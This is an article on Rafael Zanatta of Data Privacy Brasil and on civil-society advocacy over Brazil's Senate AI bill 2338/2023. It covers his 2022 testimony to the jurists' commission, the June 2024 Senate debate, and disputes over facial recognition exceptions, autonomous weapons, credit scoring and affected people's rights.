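# Rafael Zanatta and civil-society advocacy on the Brazilian Senate's AI bill

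## Zanatta, his organisation and the path of the AI bill

Rafael Zanatta is a Brazilian legal scholar and the executive director of Data Privacy Brasil, an organisation that does research, training and advocacy on data protection. He was among the civil-society advocates who tried to shape the general law on artificial intelligence that the Brazilian Senate drafted between 2022 and 2024. He argued for enforceable rights for people affected by AI systems, and for stricter duties on companies whose systems could cause more harm. The Senate passed the resulting text, Bill 2338/2023, on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, where it was still pending in late 2026.

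Zanatta took part in the Senate debate at three points: he testified to a commission of jurists in May 2022, spoke in the Senate chamber in June 2024, and was involved in a dispute over industry lobbying in the weeks before the vote. All three reflected a disagreement that predates the bill, about whether Brazil needed a statement of principles for AI or a set of graded obligations.

### Zanatta and Data Privacy Brasil

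Zanatta specialises in personal data law, particularly collective protection. His Data Privacy Brasil biography lists master's degrees from the University of São Paulo and the University of Turin, a doctorate from São Paulo's Institute of Energy and Environment, and a 2023 book on the collective protection of personal data in Brazil. He previously coordinated the digital rights programme at Idec, a consumer protection institute, and led a project at InternetLab, a research centre on law and technology. *Rafael Zanatta*, an older profile from the IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals, gives his doctoral research topic as diffuse rights and data protection.

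In Brazilian law, a "diffuse right" belongs to an indeterminate group of people connected by a shared circumstance and cannot be divided into individual shares. The right to clean air is the usual example. Public prosecutors and qualifying associations can sue over a diffuse right without naming each person harmed. The idea fits automated decisions well, because a bias against job applicants from poor districts becomes visible only across thousands of decisions, and each rejected applicant sees just one.

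Zanatta has remained at Data Privacy Brasil, but his post has changed since 2024. Mariana Rielli became co-executive director in July 2023 and led the organisation with him during the Senate's decisive year. Zanatta still described himself as co-director when the Global Network Initiative, a body of technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors, announced his election to its board. He took a non-voting alternate seat in January 2025, according to the Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Rafael Zanatta to its Board of Directors* (2025). Rielli gave up the co-directorship in July 2026 and now sits on Data Privacy Brasil's Members' Council. The organisation currently lists only Zanatta as executive director.

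Data Privacy Brasil began in 2018 as a training school for people who work with data protection rules, and a non-profit research association grew out of it in 2020. Zanatta spoke for the association, which remained separate from the school throughout the Senate's work on the bill. The two merged their operations in 2026. The organisation says the school has trained more than 6,000 professionals, and its clients have included the National Data Protection Authority and the justice system. The association publishes research and takes positions on legislation, often without naming an individual author. These unsigned texts are good evidence of what the association wanted, but weaker evidence of how Zanatta would have put it.

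Bruno Bioni, a co-founder of Data Privacy Brasil who now chairs its Members' Council, sat on the commission of jurists that drafted the Senate's text. When Zanatta testified to the commission in 2022, its members therefore included a colleague. Similarities between the association's requests and the jurists' draft are weak evidence of outside persuasion, since a member of the commission already shared some of the association's thinking. The connection does not show that Bioni steered the draft towards the association's wishes.

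The association also belongs to Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR), a coalition of more than 50 Brazilian civil-society and academic organisations that work on digital rights. Idec, Zanatta's former employer, is another member. The CDR's joint statements are compromises among their signatories, so a demand in one may go further than Data Privacy Brasil would have gone alone, or less far.

### Principles or graded duties

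The deputy Eduardo Bismarck proposed Bill 21/2020 in 2020, and the Chamber of Deputies passed it in September 2021. According to its official summary, printed in a Senate committee agenda (Senado Federal, *Pauta da 16ª Reunião da CTIA*, 2024), the bill sets out "foundations, principles and guidelines" for developing and applying AI. Critics saw it as a statement of general values that created few enforceable duties or penalties.

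There is a reasonable case for such a law. AI changes quickly, and detailed rules may be out of date before regulators learn to apply them. Brazil already has consumer, labour and data protection law, and existing regulators know their sectors. Under Bill 21/2020, public authorities were therefore to write specific rules for AI only where strictly necessary. The bill made fault the normal basis of liability, so an injured person would usually have to show that somebody had acted wrongly. It mentioned risk only as guidance to public bodies that might regulate later, and it placed few immediate obligations on companies.

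Under risk-based regulation, the legislator sorts uses of AI by the harm they could cause and attaches duties to each level. The bill's two upper categories are excessive-risk uses, which it prohibits, and high-risk uses, which it allows under added duties. According to the Brazilian news outlet Brasil de Fato (2024), the classification depends on a tool's impact on human life and fundamental rights. A national system for AI regulation and governance, known as the SIA, would handle supervision, linking a coordinating authority with existing sector regulators.

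Suppose a retailer receives several thousand applications for shop jobs and buys a program that ranks them, so that recruiters read only the top few hundred. Bill 21/2020 named non-discrimination and transparency among its principles, but it contained no fines of its own and did not oblige the retailer to test the ranking before relying on it. An applicant who suspected bias would have had to turn to other statutes, chiefly the general data protection law, which lets people request a review of fully automated decisions about them. To make that request, the applicant must first find out that a program did the ranking.

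The text the Senate passed in December 2024 classifies the screening and evaluation of job candidates as high-risk. Companies would have to document the system, test its reliability and take measures against discriminatory bias. They would also have to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented analysis of how the system may affect fundamental rights and how they intend to prevent harm. The developer and the employer would divide this work according to their roles. Applicants would gain the right to receive an explanation, contest the result and obtain human review. Fines could reach 50 million reais for each violation, or 2% of a company group's revenue in Brazil.

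A principles-only law leaves it mostly to the injured person and the courts to look for the problem after the harm has happened, while the risk-based model requires the company to look beforehand and keep a record that a regulator can read. Whether that requirement is worthwhile depends in large part on how often such harm would otherwise go unnoticed, and on how heavy the paperwork would be for a firm that only rents a screening tool.

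Business opinion on the bill's costs to companies varies, and companies can want an AI law while objecting to most of what is in this one. The industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais (FIEMG, 2025) studied the Senate's text for its effects on companies and treated the absence of a specific AI law as itself a source of legal uncertainty. It wanted clear rules that promote innovation without compromising safety or fundamental rights, aims that most of the bill's defenders could also endorse. An article in the business daily Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) was harsher, warning that the bill might produce the opposite of the predictability it was meant to provide if the Chamber kept it unchanged.

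### From three early bills to the Chamber of Deputies

The bill has passed through several bodies with similar names, and the dates below give their order.

- 2019 to 2021: members of Congress filed three AI bills. As an opinion article, RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, lists them, they were Bill 5051/2019 by Senator Styvenson Valentim, Bill 21/2020 by Bismarck, and Bill 872/2021 by Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo.
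- February to December 2022: the Senate appointed the commission of jurists (CJSUBIA) to draft a text that could replace all three. The commission held hearings, Zanatta's among them, and delivered its report and draft in December.
- May 2023: Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, filed the jurists' draft under his own name as Bill 2338/2023.
- 15 August 2023: the Senate approved the creation of a temporary AI committee (CTIA) to examine the pending bills. Senator Carlos Viana chaired it, and Senator Eduardo Gomes became its rapporteur, the member who writes the report and the text for the vote.
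- 5 December 2024: the CTIA approved the bill.
- 10 December 2024: the full Senate passed it.
- 17 March 2025: the Senate sent the text to the Chamber, according to the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*.
- 20 May to 30 September 2025: a special committee of the Chamber held 12 public hearings, which Data Privacy Brasil (2025) later summarised in a report.
- June and July 2026: Brazilian media reported that the Chamber had postponed its vote, first to allow talks with the Senate and then until after the October elections.

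In 2021 the principles-only model was ahead because Bill 21/2020 had already passed one house and needed only the other's approval. It lost that advantage when the Senate asked jurists for a new draft. The CTIA still handled Bill 21/2020 jointly with Pacheco's bill, so Gomes had to report on both and either choose between them or combine them. The number of bills kept growing, and a committee report hosted by the legal news site Migalhas also lists narrower proposals, including one on the use of dead people's images and voices and another on misleading advertising made with AI.

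The committee's vote was originally due in July 2024. Viana postponed it, and Gomes presented a new version of the text on 28 November, only a week before the committee voted. Brasil de Fato reported his view that this version balanced fundamental rights against the conditions for technological development. Opponents and supporters fought over the late changes, but the formal votes show little of that. The committee approved the text after an agreement among the party groups, by a symbolic vote, in which the chair announces the result without recording each member's choice. According to the transcript of the meeting, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), the committee's chair thanked Pacheco for working personally towards consensus. The agreement among party groups does not show how many senators were content with the text, although later accounts sometimes call the Senate's approval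 unanimous.

After the bill moved to the lower house, Data Privacy Brasil sent the special committee a written submission in September 2025, *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025). The committee held a seminar in Fortaleza on 24 November 2025, which Carneiro and Fernandes, two of the Chamber's legislative consultants, summarised in *Informação Técnica*. By May 2026 the federal government had proposed a separate companion bill to create the SIA, probably because the Constitution allows only the president to propose laws that set up bodies within the federal executive.

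A vote seemed close in June 2026, but the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed it and made progress depend on prior talks with the Senate, as Lins reported on 9 June in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). The report by the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was also unfinished, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026). Motta's condition makes sense under Brazil's legislative rules. If deputies amend a bill that began in the Senate, it returns to the senators, who can accept or reject the changes. Without prior agreement, deputies could take a difficult vote on amendments that the Senate then rejects.

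In mid-July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote had been delayed further, until after the elections, and that companies meanwhile faced strict and immediate demands from the Superior Electoral Court for the 2026 campaign. Ribeiro was still rapporteur in late August, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) described him as keeping the subject on his agenda during the campaign. On 1 October the Senate's news service, Senado Notícias, reported in *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) that 37 other proposals were attached to the bill in the Chamber.

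The elections have since passed, and the bill is not law. Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, still placed it in the Chamber on 5 November, and there was no sign of a vote by early December. On 3 December the Chamber passed a separate measure, Bill 4675/25, which gives the competition authority new powers over large digital platforms, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. When the current legislature ends on 31 January 2027, the Chamber's standing rules will shelve many unfinished bills but not those that came from the Senate, so Bill 2338/2023 should survive. The special committee would not survive, and the new Chamber would have to decide who takes over Ribeiro's report.

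## The May 2022 testimony to the commission of jurists

The commission of jurists held public hearings on four days in April and May 2022, divided into twelve panels. Zanatta spoke by video link on the last day, 13 May, in the eleventh panel, which dealt with who should supervise and enforce an AI law. Each of the panel's six speakers had 12 minutes before taking the commissioners' questions. According to the Senado Federal transcript, Zanatta spoke mainly about why binding rules were necessary and what civil society would need to help enforce them, and said little about which body should be responsible for enforcement.

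### The case against ethical principles

Zanatta began by arguing that Brazil had to go beyond self-regulation and statements of principle. He relied first on Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, who had surveyed published principles for AI ethics and compared the field with medicine. Doctors belong to an organised profession with a long history of fiduciary duties, which oblige them to put the patient's interests first. They can lose the right to practise if they break those duties, a kind of penalty that programmers who ignore an AI charter don't usually face. Zanatta concluded that ethical values alone could not deal with a regulatory problem this complex.

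He also drew on a text by Julia Black and Andrew Murray of the London School of Economics, which Data Privacy Brasil had translated. In his account, they criticised loose principles for not reflecting the scale of the risks and for assuming an individual consumer who can choose well in a market. That assumption fits badly with automated hiring, where rejected applicants are not buying anything. Zanatta said that without an established AI profession, codes of conduct were a kind of crutch.

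Zanatta then said that companies and other economic actors were trying to turn a legal discussion into one about abstract ethical principles, "dehydrating" the capacity to make meaningful rules. He presented this as a debate among scholars and gave no Brazilian example. Not all the business speakers on his panel defended a principles-only law. Andriei Gutierrez of the digital economy chamber camara-e.net called Bill 21/2020 a good model to start from, but Rony Vainzof of the commerce federation Fecomercio conceded that it lacked minimum guarantees of governance.

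Data Privacy Brasil had taken a similar position in its 2020 submission to the science ministry's consultation on AI. By Zanatta's account, it asked for positive human-rights obligations and for due diligence on discrimination, meaning that organisations would have to look for discriminatory effects and deal with them.

### Polycentric and responsive regulation

Under "command and control", a state agency sets rules and punishes companies that break them. Zanatta thought it short-sighted to see regulation only as this two-way relationship. In polycentric regulation, several connected actors work on a common problem. He counted research centres, think tanks and public-interest coalitions such as the CDR among these actors, as well as companies that commit themselves to changing their conduct. For example, university researchers might test a hiring program for bias while a consumer association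 collects complaints, and a public authority might use the test results and complaints to open a case.

Zanatta described regulation as a process in which organisations influence other organisations, and said that people had to decide which behaviour they wanted to change before they could discuss enforcement in any depth. He wanted the law to reduce discrimination caused by negligence or by the under-representation of groups in data. He also asked for continuing tests that involved affected groups, and for independent experts to review AI systems. He valued due process and democratic participation as well as efficiency and technical performance.

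Zanatta was more cautious about "responsive regulation", a theory that several speakers favoured. Paloma Mendes of GovDados, an association concerned with public governance of personal data, described it as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion and supervised self-regulation, and moves up to warnings and heavier sanctions if a company keeps breaking the rules. Companies that comply face less state intervention.

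Zanatta argued that this approach is difficult to operate in peripheral countries, citing a 2004 paper by John Braithwaite, whom he credited with coining the term. Brazilian civil-society groups often had little money, and public universities faced funding problems and hostility to science. Regulators offered few openings for outside pressure, while companies could lobby or organise events with decision-makers. These conditions matter because a regulator that hears mainly from the companies it supervises may not notice when persuasion has failed, and so may stay at the base of the pyramid for too long.

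In his closing reply, Zanatta argued that responsive regulation had never meant deregulation. He said it had emerged as a strategy against the dismantling of state regulation under Reagan and Thatcher and had always included the power to punish. He accepted the theory but doubted that Brazil could apply it without first strengthening the groups outside government.

His proposals were mostly about building that strength:

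- The diffuse-rights fund, which receives compensation from collective lawsuits, should support projects of this kind. He also called for more support for scientific research.
- Public-interest groups should have formal procedures for taking part in regulation, and impact assessments should be designed with rights of participation in mind.
- Specialised civil-society organisations should work with the justice system on civil inquiries, the investigations that Brazilian public prosecutors conduct before deciding whether to sue.
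- Institutions should develop the capacity for technical examinations, civil audits and due diligence centred on human rights and abusive discrimination.

His proposals were outlines rather than draft provisions. He did not say how much money the groups would need or who would choose them, and he left open which authority should enforce the law. He described the package as much more complex than the choice of an authority.

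### Disagreement over the regulator

Fernando Filgueiras, a professor at the Federal University of Goiás, also argued for polycentric regulation, but he mainly meant cooperation among state bodies. He said that AI was a general-purpose tool and that a single AI agency would be like a regulator for the screwdriver used to build a car. He wanted existing bodies to regulate the uses they already understood. For example, the competition authority, Cade, would handle algorithmic price-fixing, and health authorities medical systems. A national council would coordinate them, although in his reply he accepted that a national authority could also do this.

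Gutierrez likewise wanted decentralised, specialised regulation, with an intergovernmental committee and a council drawn from several sectors. He opposed writing a full list of risk categories into the law. Under his proposal, Parliament would name the interests at stake, such as life, fundamental rights and the environment, the committee would set the categories, and sector agencies would apply them in context. He pointed out that much industrial AI, such as a system that decides whether to pick a tomato, involves no personal data and little danger.

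In a joint submission the following month, the CDR discussed the same choice, distinguishing a "prescriptive" method, which fixes high-risk sectors and uses in advance, from a "procedural" one, which examines each system through a series of questions (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2022). With fixed categories, companies and affected people know earlier which duties apply, but the categories may include harmless uses and miss new dangers. Gutierrez's version leaned towards case-by-case judgement, which would have left much of the law's practical reach undecided when Congress voted.

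Vainzof proposed co-regulation, in which the law would set minimum governance requirements, private self-regulatory bodies would write codes of conduct for their sectors, and public authorities could recognise the codes and check whether they worked. He acknowledged the harms, citing a recruitment system that had learned to favour men because most earlier applicants were male. But he thought persuasion usually cost less than punishment, and he wanted to avoid advance interventions that might inhibit investment. He would have relied on existing sector rules and the courts for penalties.

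Raquel Saraiva spoke for IP.rec, a Recife research institute and fellow member of the CDR. Like Zanatta, she rejected Bill 21/2020 as too weak, and she argued that an enforcement body would have had almost nothing to enforce under it. But she opposed creating a new authority for every technology. She thought the courts could and should deal with violations, and proposed a council with equal representation for government, business, civil society and academia.

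Zanatta saw a larger role for administrative enforcement, saying there should be no doubt that the law needed administrative sanctions, which a public body can impose without first winning a lawsuit. Mendes went further and asked for an independent regulator, arguing that such enforcement was not the proper role of the courts. The non-business speakers agreed that principles were not enough but disagreed about who should act when a company broke the law.

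Zanatta claimed that no serious group of policymakers was relying only on liability after harm. Vainzof came fairly close to that position by relying on existing sanctions and the courts, although he accepted some minimum duties in advance. The discussion on Zanatta's own panel therefore did not fully support his claim of consensus.

The commissioners found weaknesses in the decentralised models. Frederico Quadros asked whether a health regulator might tolerate intrusions on privacy for the sake of better medicine. Clara Iglesias Keller observed that Brazilian councils traditionally give non-binding advice, which would make a council a poor substitute for an enforcement agency. Estela Aranha added that only ten economic sectors had regulatory agencies, so most consumer relations would have no specialised regulator. Her objection applied particularly to the proposals of Filgueiras and Vainzof,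 which depended on existing bodies.

### The jurists' draft and the voices behind it

The jurists approved their draft on 1 December 2022. In the explanatory memorandum, which Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022) reproduces, they combined risk-based regulation with rights for affected people. They gave impact assessments a public character and proposed a public database of them. They also provided for co-regulation and treated codes of good practice as a sign of good faith. The draft itself included administrative fines and left it to the federal executive to designate the enforcement authority.

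This text includes much of what Zanatta had wanted, such as duties that applied before any harm occurred, as well as Vainzof's codes of conduct. However, the memorandum contains nothing about funding for the organisations that were supposed to scrutinise companies, although Zanatta had raised concerns about resources. The jurists attributed their emphasis on impact assessments to American and European experience. This, like Bioni's membership of the commission, is a reason not to credit the overlap to Zanatta's testimony.

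At the meeting on the final report, the opening speaker said that the text reflected the consensus, or at least the average, of opinions from the hearings and other sources, according to a separate Senado Federal transcript. *Participação Cidadã e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial* (García and Venturini, 2024) examines whose opinions the commission received through the hearings, the written contributions and an international seminar it held in June 2022. Both researchers work at Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital-rights organisation, and Venturini had spoken on Panel 7.

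They built a database from the Senate's lists of participants and sorted the speakers by their published affiliations. For the written contributions, they used the sectors that Senate staff had assigned. A speaker with two affiliations could count twice, so the 61 hearing speakers produced 63 records.

| Sector | Public hearings | Written contributions | International seminar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
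| Academia | 26 (41.3%) | 13 (12.4%) | 11 (42.3%) |
| Private sector | 19 (30.2%) | 37 (35.2%) | 5 (19.2%) |
| Civil society | 13 (20.6%) | 19 (18.1%) | 6 (23.1%) |
| Government | 5 (7.9%) | 6 (5.7%) | 4 (15.4%) |
| Individuals | 0 | 30 (28.6%) | 0 |

Academics dominated the hearings, where the commission chose the speakers, while business dominated the written contributions, which anyone could send. Business associations, rather than single companies, sent 32 of the 37 private-sector contributions. García and Venturini inferred that business had more staff and money for this work, though they did not measure resources directly. They found no submissions from trade unions. Most contributors in the "individual" category had institutional affiliations, so that category is less independent than it looks.

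Speakers were also concentrated geographically, with 40 of the 50 hearing records from Brazil belonging to institutions in São Paulo, Brasília or Rio de Janeiro. The researchers did not analyse race or gender because the Senate had published no suitable data. IRIS's *Artificial intelligence in Brazil* (2022), a post by a researcher who had spoken on Panel 3, reported that 25% of 60 speakers were Black. Its author described the hearings as the commission's response to the CDR's criticism that the commission had no Black or Indigenous members.

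These counts measure access and are a poor guide to influence or opinion. Filgueiras counts as an academic, but he preferred a regulator closer to the one the business speakers wanted than to the one Mendes wanted. Zanatta's panel was also unusual because half its speakers represented non-business associations.

### Bruno Bioni's seat on the commission

Zanatta told the commission at the start of his speech that he directed Data Privacy Brasil with Bioni, a member of the commission. Anyone watching the hearing could therefore take the connection into account, but it still gave the organisation access that few others had. Senado Federal's *Discurso Comissão de Juristas* (2022), a speech by the commission's chair, lists two other speakers under the organisation's name. One of them, Renato Leite Monteiro, is listed as representing both Data Privacy Brasil and Twitter, which shows how difficult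 it can be to assign a speaker to one sector.

On 18 May, five days after the testimony, the commission created five working subgroups and made Bioni one of the coordinators. The subgroups covered concepts, rights and governance, risk and impact assessment, innovation, and enforcement. The chair did not specify in the speech which coordinator led which subgroup, so it is unclear whether Bioni led the work closest to Zanatta's testimony. He was one of 18 members of the commission, and Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur.

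During Panel 11, Bioni asked the speakers whether decentralised regulation was compatible with a new authority and, if so, how the law should divide their powers. Vainzof answered that the two could coexist, though he did not want a central authority. Zanatta used his three minutes to defend sanctions and did not answer the question from Bioni, his colleague, so the exchange gives little sign that he and Bioni had prepared a joint position on the regulator.

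Data Privacy Brasil and Bioni later sought a legal opinion on this division of powers. Palma (2025), in *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338*, concluded that the authority coordinating the SIA should mainly issue general rules and support cooperation among regulators. It would also be the "residual" regulator, which could cover the activities Aranha had worried about in 2022, those without a specialised agency.

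## The June 2024 Senate debate and the coalition's demands

Zanatta next spoke to the Senate on 11 June 2024, four days after Gomes, the rapporteur, had published a new version of the bill. He was one of 14 invited speakers, each given ten minutes, at a debate in the Senate chamber. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *76ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2024), Gomes expected the CTIA to vote the next day and the full Senate a week later. Gomes said that laws containing only principles amounted to deregulation, so he now agreed with Zanatta on the main question of the 2022 hearing. Most speakers argued about which uses of AI the bill should restrict and how much work it should require of companies, although some business speakers still preferred a lighter law.

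### What Zanatta praised and requested

Zanatta spoke by video link on behalf of Data Privacy Brasil, and much of his speech was praise. He said that Brazil did not have to copy Europe or the United States, and that the text combined risk-based regulation with the values of the Brazilian constitution.

Zanatta approved of how the bill divided the work of identifying risks. He thought the state could not know every danger from AI, so several groups had to look for them together, which required some transparency about every system, including those that seemed harmless. He also praised the right to non-discrimination, which covered indirect bias. For example, a hiring program that marks down applicants with long commutes could exclude people from poor districts without using data on income or race. He welcomed the new ban on autonomous weapons too, and recalled that the CDR and other civil-society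 groups had criticised the earlier wording.

His most specific request was that senators reopen the discussion of a moratorium on facial recognition, and he named the provision they would have to change. He cited social-science research on the technology's harm to vulnerable groups and argued that the constitution obliged Brazil to reduce their oppression. He did not say how long the moratorium should last or what evidence would justify ending it.

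Zanatta also asked the senators to look closely at two other problems. The first was the use of children's images to train generative AI, which the television news programme Jornal Nacional had reported on the evening before. He considered this a severe risk to children's rights over their image and identity. The second concerned the people who label data, moderate content and supervise machine learning, often for outsourcing firms. He credited the bill with affirming the value of decent work, but thought it could be firmer on the dignity of these workers. He proposed no specific rule for either problem.

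Finally, he asked for an expert panel within the SIA that would advise but not make decisions. He wanted to connect it with the Global Digital Compact, an agreement that UN member states were then negotiating, so that Brazilian scientists could take part in similar panels at the global level. He added that this work should include researchers at civil-society organisations alongside company scientists.

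### Disagreement over credit, costs and timing

Marcos Barbosa Pinto, the finance ministry's secretary for economic reforms, supported the bill but defended Gomes's decision to leave credit scoring off the high-risk list. He accepted that algorithms discriminate by gender and race, but he thought the European case for strict rules did not apply in Brazil. Consumer loans in Europe cost about 10% a year, he said, so refusing someone a loan came close to denying a basic right. In Brazil the average was about 10% a month, and many people already owed too much. He also argued that new lenders lacked the large banks' historical data and could compete only by using algorithms. Regulators could still add credit scoring to the list later.

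Estela Aranha, who had served on the commission of jurists and now sat on a UN advisory body on AI, disagreed. She argued that a credit score can disadvantage women or Black people without using gender or race as an input, and that the disadvantage accumulates because access to credit affects later opportunities. She doubted that testing for this would keep new lenders out, since financial regulation already cost them far more. As a compromise, which she had discussed with the finance ministry, she proposed requiring lenders and credit bureaus to test their scoring for discrimination and correct any they found, without the other consequences of a high-risk label, such as stricter liability.

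Barbosa Pinto's point about interest rates concerns how many loans Brazilians should receive, so it does not address Aranha's concern that two people equally able to repay might receive different decisions. His argument about competition is a more direct objection to the high-risk label, but he did not estimate what the added duties would cost a new lender.

Dora Kaufman, an AI specialist, considered the duties for high-risk systems, including the algorithmic impact assessment, too complex and expensive. Large companies can afford lawyers and specialist staff more easily than small ones, so these duties could concentrate the market. She thought the new version of the bill was much better than the first but not yet ready for a vote, and asked for more time. She also wanted stricter rules in other areas, with binding environmental indicators and no exemption for open-source AI.

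Marcelo Almeida spoke for Abes, the Brazilian association of software companies, and wanted a law based mainly on principles. He pointed out that Bill 21/2020 had 10 articles while the new text had 74, and estimated that 95% of the new text dealt with rights, duties and obligations and only 5% with innovation. He also opposed the provisions on workers' rights and copyright. His percentages are a poor measure of compliance costs, since most of the duties apply only to some systems.

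The available cost figures came from Europe, and neither speaker who cited them had an estimate for Brazil. Rony Vainzof, again representing Fecomercio, cited a 2021 forecast that a small company using high-risk AI could face costs of more than 400,000 euros under the EU's AI law. Three weeks later Paula Guedes, speaking for the CDR, cited a European Commission study that put only 5% to 15% of AI systems in the high-risk category. She said the extra cost for these would be close to zero in sectors that already had similar duties, and 5% to 10% elsewhere. Both figures can be right, because a duty that affects few systems may still ruin a small firm that sells one of them.

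Gomes agreed that the text needed adjustments but refused to stop the process to make them. He said lawmakers could improve it in the committee, in the full Senate and then in the Chamber.

### The coalition's requests to the CTIA

The CDR had put its case to Gomes a month before the debate. On 9 May 2024 it joined five other groups, among them the campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Get My Face Out of Your Sights"), in sending him line-by-line amendments to a preliminary draft of 24 April. In this submission, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and its partners asked him to:

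- prohibit all real-time biometric identification at a distance in public spaces, which in practice mostly means facial recognition, and delete the draft's four exceptions;
- delete the provisions that allowed autonomous weapons under certain conditions;
- restore a list of high-risk uses, including credit scoring, which the draft had replaced with criteria for the SIA to apply later.

They also wanted the law to prohibit developing and distributing excessive-risk systems, because the April draft prohibited only their implementation and use.

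By the time Guedes testified to the CTIA on 2 July, Gomes had revised the bill to ban autonomous weapons, add development to the prohibited acts and restore a high-risk list. Guedes, a researcher in the CDR's working group on AI, urged the senators to approve the latest version, published on 18 June. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *18ª* (2024), she also raised two urgent criticisms. She wanted no exceptions for facial recognition in policing and criminal justice, and credit scoring back on the high-risk list because access to credit affects people's ability to exercise other rights.

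The coalition asked for more than Zanatta on both points. He asked for a moratorium, which suspends a technology but leaves its return open, whereas the coalition wanted a ban with no end date. His speech did not mention credit scoring. He may have chosen a request that senators could accept more easily just before a vote, and the difference is weak evidence of a disagreement because Data Privacy Brasil belonged to the coalition. Zanatta and Rielli (2024) wrote in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* that their organisation had opposed remote facial recognition throughout 2024. Zanatta also raised children's images and data workers, which were not among the submission's three subjects or Guedes's two urgent criticisms.

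Zanatta and Rielli analysed the text that the CTIA approved on 5 December, before the full Senate's vote. Their summary of its high-risk list does not include credit scoring, so the coalition lost on this point. The list does cover systems that determine access to essential private services, and a regulator might later treat some kinds of lending as essential.

### Facial recognition and autonomous weapons in the bill

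Police facial recognition usually works by recording the people who pass a camera, turning each face into a set of measurements, and checking these against a database of wanted people. Searching for one fugitive therefore involves scanning everyone who passes, which is why the coalition objected to every exception, however narrow.

The December text classifies real-time biometric identification at a distance in public spaces as an excessive risk and prohibits it, but it allows the technology for:

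- criminal investigations, with a judge's prior authorisation, if there is reasonable evidence that the person took part in a crime, no other way to obtain the proof, and the offence is not a minor one;
- searches for victims of crime or missing people, and cases of serious and imminent threat to life or physical safety;
- crimes in progress that carry more than two years in prison, with immediate notice to a judge;
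- recapturing escaped defendants, and enforcing arrest warrants and restrictions ordered by a court.

According to text quoted in a Senado Federal document, use in these cases must be proportionate and strictly necessary, and the responsible public official must review what the algorithm infers. For example, an official would have to check a match before relying on it. Zanatta and Rielli add that public authorities using biometric identification must carry out an algorithmic impact assessment.

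The April draft had almost the same four exceptions, and the main addition since then is the duty to notify a judge about crimes in progress. The text includes neither Zanatta's moratorium nor the coalition's ban. The exception for arrest warrants is particularly broad, because a city always has outstanding warrants and could cite them to keep its cameras running. The prohibition also covers only real-time identification, so it does not apply when police search recorded footage.

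Gomes told the June session that he had loosened the rules out of respect for laws that already authorised the technology. Pablo Nunes, who coordinates a network of public-security observatories and the monitoring project Panóptico, argued against the exceptions in the same debate. He cited American studies of three facial recognition programs that found higher error rates for Black women than for white men, with the largest gap exceeding 30%. Panóptico had recorded 17 wrongful detentions in Brazil, mostly of Black people. In one case, police wrongly identified a football supporter in Sergipe, and the state's governor suspended the system.

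These cases show that the harm is real, but measuring how often it occurs would require knowing how many people the systems scanned and how many they identified correctly. Nunes also said that robberies and thefts rose in Copacabana while the police were using the technology in 2019. Without a comparison with similar districts, that rise is weak evidence of whether the cameras worked.

Senator Marcos Pontes agreed that facial recognition made more errors with Black people and said it could count as high-risk for now. He expected the technology to improve and wanted regulators to be able to lower its classification. Nunes had already answered this kind of argument by citing tests by the US standards institute NIST, in which error rates stayed higher for some groups even as overall accuracy improved. The coalition also objected that these systems scan everyone in the street, which better accuracy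 would not change.

The coalition continued to object after the bill reached the Chamber. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) argued that the exceptions legalised much of what police were already doing and left it in a "normative limbo", because the bill did not specify the permitted uses' risk level or which governance rules applied to them. In December 2025 CDR members opposed the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, over a proposal to loosen the rules further, according to Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* (2025). Congress may also settle the matter through a separate bill from the Chamber, with general rules for facial recognition by public bodies and operators of essential services, which reached the Senate on 1 September 2026 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023*, 2026).

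Civil society had much more success on autonomous weapons. The April draft defined these as systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It banned them only if they escaped meaningful human control, had unpredictable or indiscriminate effects, or violated international humanitarian law, and it set conditions for using the rest. The coalition and its partners argued that no one should delegate decisions about life and death to machines, and that Brazil should regulate such weapons in a separate law after a fuller debate. Gomes removed the conditions in June, saying it was not the time to allow loopholes, and the December text kept the full ban.

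The timing suggests that the criticism helped, although Gomes did not say whose arguments had persuaded him. Zanatta's speech cannot have caused the change, because the version he praised already contained it. The coalition had pointed out that the April draft excluded AI for national defence from the law altogether, and a weapons ban would do little to restrain the armed forces under such an exclusion.

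### The rights of affected people

According to Zanatta and Rielli, the December text gives everyone affected by an AI system the right to know that they are dealing with one, the right to privacy and data protection, and the right not to suffer unlawful or abusive discrimination. The rights to explanation, challenge and human review that job applicants would gain apply only to high-risk systems. Someone chatting with a shop's low-risk customer-service program would have only the three general rights.

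The non-discrimination right that Zanatta had praised therefore survived, but the June version was broader in that it also gave people a right to human participation in decisions by any AI system, whatever its risk. Vainzof objected that this contradicted the idea of risk-based regulation and would make most systems in Brazil almost impossible to run. He wanted the Senate to delete this right and the duty to assess every system's risk before it went on the market. Guedes defended the preliminary assessment in July, arguing that it only established which duties applied and did not stop anyone from using a system.

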